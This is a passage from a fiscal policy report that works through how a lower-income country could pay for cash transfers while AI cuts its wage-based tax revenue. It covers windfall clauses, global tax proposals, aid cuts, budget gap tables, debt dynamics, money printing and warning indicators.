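Here B is the cost of the transfer and R is AI-related capital income, both as shares of GDP. The government captures a share Θ of that income through taxes or ownership, and c is the share that goes on running and compliance costs. R rises with AI's productivity, γ, which equals 1 for automation before AI. Solving for γ gives the threshold:

γ* = (B ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × m))^σ

The term m combines the size of the capital stock with the share of tasks that machines can do, and σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another.

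For the United States, Nayebi sets the transfer at 11% of GDP, enough for $12,000 a year per adult. Nayebi assumes that the government captures 14.5% of AI income, roughly the share of profits that federal company tax takes. Nayebi also assumes that costs use up 60%, machines can do 42% of tasks and σ is 0.66. AI would then have to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation to fund the transfer. If the government captured a third of AI income, 3.2 times would be enough.

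The first of those results can't be right. With these numbers, the government keeps only 5.8 cents of each dollar of AI income, so it would need AI income worth 190% of GDP to pay for the transfer. AI income can't exceed GDP, but the formula doesn't include that limit. With one-third capture, the government would need AI income worth 83% of GDP, which is possible but would leave very little for anyone who works. The model still supports Nayebi's broader point that better AI won't pay for a transfer unless the government can claim the income.

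That claim is weaker in a country that imports its AI. Suppose the example country wants to spend 4% of GDP and captures 15% of AI income through company tax. With the same costs, it would need AI income worth 67% of GDP, or 333% if four-fifths of that income belonged to foreign companies it couldn't tax. Adding a 10% withholding tax on the foreign companies' gross receipts would lower the 333% to 43%, because that tax applies before costs. But even in the severe case, the country's payments to foreign digital firms reach only 6% of GDP.

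In Nayebi's model, a transfer is easier to fund when a few companies dominate AI, because the government can tax their larger profits. But the example country imports its AI, so it would pay those companies' higher prices while another government taxed most of their profits.

Nayebi accepts that the country where an AI company is headquartered may not have the only fair claim to its profits, since workers, data and minerals come from many places. Poorer countries could use that argument in negotiations, but it doesn't raise revenue by itself.

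### Proposals to share the money across borders

Four proposals would send some of the gains abroad. The amounts below are yearly and depend on the assumptions in the paragraphs that follow.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | What the example country might get | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies with enormous profits | The companies and the fund's managers | Nothing now, or $2.0 billion if one company earned $2 trillion | A contract, once a company signs |
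| Progressive global corporate tax | The most profitable multinationals | Governments, through the OECD | $45 million | None yet |
| AI commons fund | AI, chip and data centre companies | Undecided | $370 million | None |
| Country dividends | About the richest 1% of people | A new international institution | $16 billion, for approved uses only | None |

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out the idea in 2020 and proposed measuring profits as a share of world output. Suppose a company agreed to give away 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. No company has ever earned that much in a year. If one earned $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion, or just under $20 for each person in the world.

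A company gives up little by signing such a clause while the profits look remote, but it will have a strong reason to escape the clause once they arrive. It could move its best models to a subsidiary that hadn't signed, or negotiate a change with whoever had the right to enforce the contract. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in a 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit a shareholding instead. A clause would protect poorer countries better if they could enforce it themselves, in a court that the company couldn't ignore.

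Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes extending the OECD's two-pillar plan. Countries where the largest multinationals have customers could tax up to half of those companies' profits above a 10% margin, instead of a quarter. The minimum tax on those companies would also rise from 15% to perhaps 25%. The Windfall Trust roughly estimates that the higher minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year worldwide.

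Little of this would reach the example country. It pays foreign digital firms $3 billion a year, and if their margin is 30%, $600 million of that is profit above the 10% threshold. A 15% tax on half of that profit would raise $45 million, or 0.015% of GDP. In the severe case, the same tax would raise $270 million, compared with $1.8 billion from a 10% withholding tax. Most of the revenue from the higher minimum tax would go to countries where multinationals report profits or have their headquarters. If governments shared the $400 billion equally among the world's people, the example country would get $4.9 billion, but the proposal doesn't suggest this.

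The Windfall Trust admits that its plan is long-term and that American opposition has already stalled part of the existing plan. It also expects companies to split into smaller firms to avoid the higher rates.

Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* makes the same argument as Sanders, that AI companies trained their models on everyone's work, but applies it worldwide. The campaign group lists possible sources of money, including a levy of 10% to 15% on AI companies' revenue above $1 billion, a tax on advanced chips and a royalty on training data. It expects the levy to raise tens of billions of dollars a year. If the fund collected $30 billion a year and split it equally among everyone in the world, each person would get $3.70.

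Equal Right leaves open whether the fund would pay people in one state, one country or the whole world. That choice matters more to the example country than the tax rate. If the United States ran the fund for Americans, the example country would receive nothing, even if the levy covered sales to that country's banks.

The Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* is by far the largest plan. It proposes new taxes on the world's biggest fortunes and incomes, on top of national taxes. For the first ten years, most of the money would go into a World Sovereign Fund, until the fund owned assets worth about 60% of world GDP. By 2050, its investments would bring in far more than the new taxes.

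Each country would receive a dividend in proportion to its population. Over the rest of the century, the dividends would average 8.8% of GDP in sub-Saharan Africa, 5.4% in South and South-East Asia and 2.2% in North America and Oceania. At the South and South-East Asian average, the example country would receive $16 billion a year, more than a third of what it now collects in tax.

A country receiving the dividend couldn't simply give the money to its people. In the benchmark plan, about half pays for climate investment and the rest for health and education, with conditions on the results. The dividend could free some domestic revenue for cash transfers if it paid for clinics the government was already funding. But under the plan, countries are also expected to increase their own spending on health and education, so much of that revenue may already have a use.

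The plan would also require governments to give an international institution taxing powers that none has today. Its total budget would average 8% to 10% of world GDP up to 2060. According to the Global Justice Project, development aid and international organisations together now receive less than 0.4% of world GDP.

### What rich countries already give

Aid is a useful test of these promises because rich governments have made similar ones for decades. In 1970, the UN General Assembly set them a target of giving 0.7% of national income. In 2024, the main donors in the OECD gave $212 billion, or 0.33%. Some of that paid for hosting refugees in the donors' own countries. Meeting the target would have added nearly $240 billion, more than three-quarters of the estimated yearly cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1% of the world's population.

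Aid has since moved further from the target. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in July 2025, and Britain decided to cut its aid budget from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. In mid-2025, the OECD expected total aid to fall by 9% to 17% that year, or $19 billion to $36 billion at 2024 levels. The upper figure is more than the commons fund would raise in the example above.

If the example country received aid worth 1% of GDP, a 17% cut in that aid would cost it $510 million a year. A 10% withholding tax on all its current payments to foreign digital firms would replace only $300 million of the loss. Its finance ministry has more reason to plan for a fall in foreign money than to budget for an AI dividend from abroad.

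A country could also ask donors for capital instead of yearly grants. The Marshall Islands began paying its residents a basic income in late 2025, at about $200 every three months. The money comes from a trust fund of more than $1.3 billion that the United States helped to build, partly as compensation for nuclear tests. The fund holds about $30,000 for each resident, and matching that for 100 million people would take $3 trillion. A smaller fund could still outlast a grant, because a new government in Washington or London couldn't easily take it back. If donors gave the example country $3 billion to invest, a 4% return would provide $120 million a year, or only $1.20 a person.

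## Building a budget that survives a fall in revenue

A finance ministry has to pay for a transfer and replace lost taxes from the same budget, so it needs to plan for both together. In the mild case below, the example country loses a tenth of its formal pay, and in the severe case it loses half. In both cases, half of the lost wages go to foreign AI companies, and the state collects no company tax on the other half. The transfer is $10 a month.

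| % of GDP | Poorest 40%, mild | Poorest 40%, severe | Everyone, mild | Everyone, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the transfer | 1.60 | 1.60 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Lost tax revenue | 0.48 | 2.41 | 0.48 | 2.41 |
| Total need | 2.08 | 4.01 | 4.48 | 6.41 |
| Three more points of VAT | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 10% withholding tax on payments abroad | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gap after these two taxes | 0.95 | 2.55 | 3.35 | 4.95 |
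| Ending fuel subsidies, after compensation | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 10% tax on interest, dividends and rent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% property tax | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Remaining gap | Surplus of 0.58 | 1.02 | 1.82 | 3.42 |

In the mild case, the country can pay its poorest 40% and have money left over, but in the severe case it can't pay them even with all five sources. Most of that shortfall comes from the lost taxes. Even if the government raised VAT, introduced the withholding tax and paid no transfer, it would still be short by 0.95% of GDP.

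Some of these assumptions are cautious. Company tax would bring in another 0.75% of GDP in the severe case if the half of the lost wages that stays in the country became taxable profit. Other assumptions are optimistic, since targeting errors would raise the cost of paying the poor from 1.6% of GDP to between 1.8% and 2.0%, and a property tax takes years to set up.

### Closing the gap in the severe case

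Halving the payment to $5 a month would save 0.8% of GDP and reduce the remaining gap from 1.02% to 0.22%. Paying $10 to only the poorest 20% would save the same amount. The narrower scheme does more for the very poorest but is more likely to miss newly poor people like the bank clerk. To keep the full transfer by cutting other spending, the government would have to cut about 7% from everything else it now pays for out of taxes.

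The government could also save 0.35% of GDP by not paying fuel compensation to people who receive the transfer. The fuel figure in the table assumes that everyone receives $26 a year to make up for higher fuel prices. People who get only the $120 a year transfer would be worse off than if they got both payments, but still better off than before.

With a universal payment, nobody would need separate compensation, and the severe gap would fall from 3.42% to 2.55% of GDP. To close the remaining gap, the government would have to cut the universal payment to about $3.60 a month, of which $2.20 would only make up for the lost fuel subsidy. With the same money, it could give everyone $2.20 and the poorest 40% another $3.60.

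High oil prices make subsidies more expensive and harder to end. Rodrigo Valdes, the IMF's fiscal chief, says in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026) that governments have spent an average of about 0.5% of GDP on holding down oil prices. Where governments don't let consumer prices rise at all, he puts the cost at 1% to 1.5% of GDP. According to The Standard's *IMF cautions countries against broad fuel subsidies*, he would rather governments give temporary cash transfers to people who need them and let fuel prices rise, because higher prices give everyone a reason to use less fuel.

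### How debt grows

A government can borrow to cover a gap, but how long it can go on doing so depends on interest and growth as well as on the size of the gap:

next year's debt ÷ GDP = (this year's debt ÷ GDP) × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + (primary deficit ÷ GDP)

The primary deficit is the amount by which spending, excluding interest, exceeds revenue. Growth here includes inflation, because rising prices raise GDP in money terms but leave most debts unchanged.

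Suppose the example country has debt worth 40% of GDP and pays 6% interest on it, while its GDP grows by 7% a year (about 3% real growth and 4% inflation). Interest takes 15% of its tax revenue. Because GDP's growth rate is higher than the interest rate, the government can run a primary deficit of 0.37% of GDP forever without raising the ratio of debt to GDP.

If the average interest rate rises to 10%, the government needs a primary surplus of 1.12% of GDP to keep debt at 40%. The difference is 1.5% of GDP a year, nearly as much as the transfer to the poorest 40%. A rise in interest rates could therefore use up the money for the transfer even if AI replaced no workers in the country.

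Now suppose the government borrows the severe gap of 2.55% of GDP every year at 10% interest and otherwise has no primary deficit. In the first year, interest and growth take the debt from 40% to 41.1% of GDP, and the new borrowing brings it to 43.7%. It reaches 59% after five years and 82% after ten. Interest then takes more than half of all tax revenue. This table shows where debt stands after ten years under other assumptions:

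| Interest and growth | No primary deficit | Deficit of 1.02% of GDP | Deficit of 2.55% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% interest, 7% growth | 36% | 46% | 61% |
| 10% interest, 7% growth | 53% | 64% | 82% |
| 10% interest, 5% growth | 64% | 76% | 95% |

Foreign-currency debt can grow even faster. If half of the country's debt is in dollars and the dollar becomes 20% more expensive, the debt rises from 40% to 44% of GDP without any new borrowing.

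### What developing countries already owe

Developing countries owed $35 trillion in public debt in 2025 and paid $995 billion in net interest, according to UNCTAD's *A world of debt* (2026). The median country spent 8.1% of government revenue on interest, nearly double the share in 2010. In 51 developing countries, interest costs more than education or more than health.

The poorest countries are under more pressure than the median suggests. In low-income countries, interest takes up over 15% of tax revenue, according to *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* (Dabla-Norris and Valdes, 2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with UNCTAD's, because UNCTAD deducts the interest governments receive and counts all revenue, including grants and royalties. Falling aid has also left gaps that some of these countries have been unable to finance (IMF, 2026).

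Down To Earth's *Developing countries lose 500 billion a year to higher borrowing costs* reports that developing countries' interest payments rose by 102% between 2014 and 2024, while their revenue rose by 39%. Many finance ministries would therefore face an AI shock with interest already taking a larger share of their revenue than a decade earlier.

### Whether AI will raise interest rates first

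AI could make this debt more expensive before it makes poorer countries richer. One reason, according to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, is that people have less incentive to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or if they expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Borrowers then have to offer them more interest. Interest rates therefore rise when expectations change, which may be long before the technology has its full effect.

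The other reason is that AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Investors who lend to them have less money for government bonds, so governments have to pay higher interest rates to attract it. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) explains how this works in the United States. Bank of America strategists say this is already raising borrowing costs in developing countries. Lesetja Kganyago, South Africa's central bank governor, said in October 2026 that the neutral interest rate, which neither speeds up nor slows down an economy, was already higher, though he couldn't say by how much.

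If investors in New York change their minds, a lower-income country's borrowing costs can rise within days, but any growth from AI has to wait until local firms adopt it. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that governments with large debts are especially exposed until then, even if AI eventually improves their growth. So far the growth is going to a few places. At the October 2026 meetings in Bangkok, Georgieva named the United States, China, India and parts of Asia as the economies whose forecasts AI had improved, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026).

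It is hard to tell how much AI has contributed to higher interest rates. The average yield on ten-year government bonds in the Group of Seven rich countries rose by more than one percentage point between February and September 2026, to its highest level in nearly two decades. Dabla-Norris and Valdes list expected AI growth as one cause, along with higher oil prices, persistent inflation and large government debts. In April, Barhoumi and colleagues found little sign in real interest rates that investors expected extremely rapid growth soon.

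The theory is also disputed. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on the safest loans falls to nearly zero. In the same model, the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Lenders don't treat poor countries' bonds as perfectly safe, so if they demand far more for taking risks, those countries' borrowing costs could rise even while America's fall.

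In late 2026, average yields on emerging-market dollar bonds were nearly one percentage point higher than in the middle of the year. Dabla-Norris and Valdes still describe financing conditions as favourable for many emerging economies, because the extra interest these countries paid compared with safer borrowers was unusually low. A country's yield is the safe rate plus this extra interest, so yields can rise even while the extra interest stays low. The extra interest could increase quickly if investors became nervous, for example after a fall in AI shares. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) lists such a fall among the three main risks to markets.

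A ministry can check whether its budget would survive higher interest rates without settling this debate. In the example country, each extra percentage point would eventually cost 0.37% of GDP, or $1.1 billion a year. If the government refinances a fifth of its debt each year, the cost in the first year is only about $220 million, so loans with long terms give it more time to adjust.

### Printing money, cheap loans from banks and capital controls

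When taxes fall short and lenders want 10% interest, a government may turn to its central bank, which can create the money for the transfers. The payments then go out on time without new taxes or outside lenders.

Suppose cash and banks' reserves at the central bank are worth 10% of GDP, and the government prints enough to cover the severe gap of 2.55% of GDP. This narrow measure of the money supply grows by about a quarter. If output grows by 3% and the rest of the increase goes into higher prices, inflation is about 22%. A fixed payment of $10 then buys what $8.20 did before after one year, and what $5.50 did after three. People also try to hold less cash when prices rise quickly, so the government has to expand the money supply by a larger percentage each year to raise the same amount.

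Iran's payments lost more than half their value to inflation. Raising payments in line with prices protects recipients better, but the government then has to print more money to fund them, and recipients still lose on any cash they keep at home.

There is a reasonable case for creating some money. If AI lets firms produce more while displaced workers spend less, prices might fall, and the central bank could add money without causing much inflation. Participants in the IMF exercise couldn't say whether prices would rise or fall overall, because investment in AI pushes them up. The case is weakest in a country that imports most of its fuel, medicine and AI services, since printing money tends to weaken the currency and make these imports more expensive.

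A government can also force banks to lend to it at low interest rates. If the example country's bank deposits are worth 40% of GDP and the government makes banks put a quarter of them into bonds that pay 4% instead of 10%, it saves 0.6% of GDP a year. This is as much as the withholding tax raises in the severe case, and it is far easier to collect.

Banks pass much of this cost on to savers and borrowers. If they pay 3% on savings while prices rise by 8%, a woman who saves $100 of her transfers for a new roof loses almost $5 in purchasing power after a year. A stallholder may be refused a loan because the bank has already lent the money to the government. If the government later can't repay, the banks that hold its bonds may fail, including those that deliver the transfer.

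According to the IMF, central banks and other domestic public institutions have absorbed much of the increase in the world's public debt since 2010. Governments didn't necessarily force these lenders to accept low interest, but relying on them makes it easier to do so.

Savers who expect to lose money at home will try to move it abroad, so a government that holds interest rates down often adds capital controls, which limit how much people can take out of the country. Temporary controls can slow a panic, but lasting ones usually create two exchange rates. If a dollar is worth 10 units of local currency at the bank and 15 on the street, a family that receives $100 from abroad through official channels loses a third of its value. Firms that can't get dollars from their bank may pay AI suppliers through unofficial channels, and the state then collects no withholding tax on those payments.

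Japan and South Korea used cheap bank lending and capital controls to finance industry while they were growing quickly. The factories they paid for later produced income the state could tax. Monthly transfers may help children stay in school, but they won't produce the revenue to repay the banks within a few years.

### How much to promise

Mongolia shows the danger of promising money before it arrives. A cautious ministry could guarantee only what it could still pay in the severe case, which is about $3.60 a month for the poorest 40% if all five sources are in place. In the mild case, the same sources would fund $13.60 a month.

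The objection to starting so low is that poor people would go without money now because of a loss that may never happen. A very small payment might also have too few supporters to survive its first budget crisis. One compromise is to guarantee $4 a month and add up to $6 each year if revenue allows. Recipients couldn't rely on the extra $6, though, and the Kenyan trials suggest that people invest more when they can count on future payments.

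The government also has to decide whether to adjust the payment over time in line with prices, which protects recipients, or tax revenue, which protects the budget. With a revenue link, a fall from 15% to 12.59% of GDP would cut the payment from $10 to $8.40. Using average revenue over three years would delay the full cut until the third year, with payments of about $9.50 in the first year and $8.90 in the second.

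A mixed rule could raise the payment with prices as long as the total cost stays below a limit of, say, 12% of tax revenue. The transfer to the poorest 40% now costs 10.7% of tax revenue. If revenue fell to 12.59% of GDP and no new taxes made up the loss, the limit would reduce the payment to about $9.40. The rule protects recipients from small falls in revenue and the budget from very large ones. But a finance minister who wants to cut the transfer could do so by cutting taxes.

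### When to expand, and how to keep money in reserve

Barhoumi and colleagues recommend transfers that governments can scale up quickly and that don't depend on formal employment. An automatic trigger is the fastest way to expand them, because parliament wouldn't have to debate the expansion while people were losing their jobs. For example, the law could add 10 million people to the transfer for a year if the number of payroll workers fell by 5%.

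That expansion would cost 0.4% of GDP just as payroll taxes were falling. It could also start by mistake if employers were only moving staff off the books. An expansion triggered in an emergency therefore needs an end date and money set aside for it. For permanent increases, it makes sense for the government to wait until a new tax has met its forecast for two years in a row.

Earmarking a tax for the transfer makes the money harder to divert and can help voters accept the tax, particularly where the government has broken an earlier promise of compensation, as in Nigeria. But the tax's revenue and the transfer's cost rarely grow at the same rate. Three percentage points of VAT would cover 59% of the cost of paying the poorest 40% today and 54% in the severe case, so the general budget would have to cover the rest.

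The withholding tax on foreign digital services suits earmarking better than most taxes, because it raises more as companies spend more of their former wage bill abroad. If the state paid the revenue into a reserve instead of spending it directly on the transfer, the reserve would grow fastest when the risk to revenue from taxes on work was increasing. If the tax raised 0.2% of GDP a year, as in the mild case, saving the cost of one year's transfer would take eight years, ignoring interest.

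Keeping a reserve is expensive for a government in debt. If it earns 4% on $4.8 billion of savings while paying 10% on its loans, it loses $288 million a year, enough to pay 2.4 million people $10 a month. The argument for keeping one anyway is that lenders may refuse to lend at any reasonable rate in a crisis. But $4.8 billion would cover the remaining gap in the severe case for only about 19 months, so a reserve can give the government time to introduce new taxes but can't replace them.

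### Signs of trouble

At unchanged tax rates, these are the changes the ministry would see in each case:

| Indicator | Mild case | Severe case | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax and payroll receipts | Down 10% | Down 50% | A recession, or employers paying staff off the books |
| Payments abroad for software and AI | Twice today's level | Six times today's level | A weaker currency, or tools that help staff without replacing them |
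| VAT receipts | Down 2% | Down 9% | People buying more from informal sellers |

In a growing economy, the ministry should measure these changes against its forecast.

A government can learn more from payroll tax receipts, payments abroad for software and company profits together than from any one of them. In an ordinary recession, firms cut both staff and software, and profits fall. If payroll tax receipts fall while payments abroad rise and profits hold up, AI is a more likely cause. The cause matters because a government can borrow to cover a temporary loss of revenue but needs new taxes to replace a lasting one.

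To spot a loss of service exports, the ministry would have to watch outsourcing firms' new contracts and payrolls. The country's payments abroad wouldn't show the loss, because the foreign client buys the AI.

Barhoumi and colleagues want governments to track AI adoption and its effect on jobs in close to real time. Most lower-income countries have no such data, but their tax offices already hold monthly payroll and VAT returns, and their central banks usually record payments abroad. Having one official compile these records every month would cost almost nothing.

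Other figures would show whether the plan itself was failing. If new taxes raised less than forecast two years running, the government would need to change them or reduce the promised transfer. If interest payments rose every year as a share of tax revenue while the government borrowed to pay the transfer, it would already be on the debt path described above. A more urgent warning would be the central bank buying government bonds that nobody else wanted.

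The ministry should publish how many payments arrived late, along with the payment's value after inflation and the length of the waiting list. A treasury short of cash can delay a payment without announcing a cut, and someone who buys food with it has to go without that money until it arrives.
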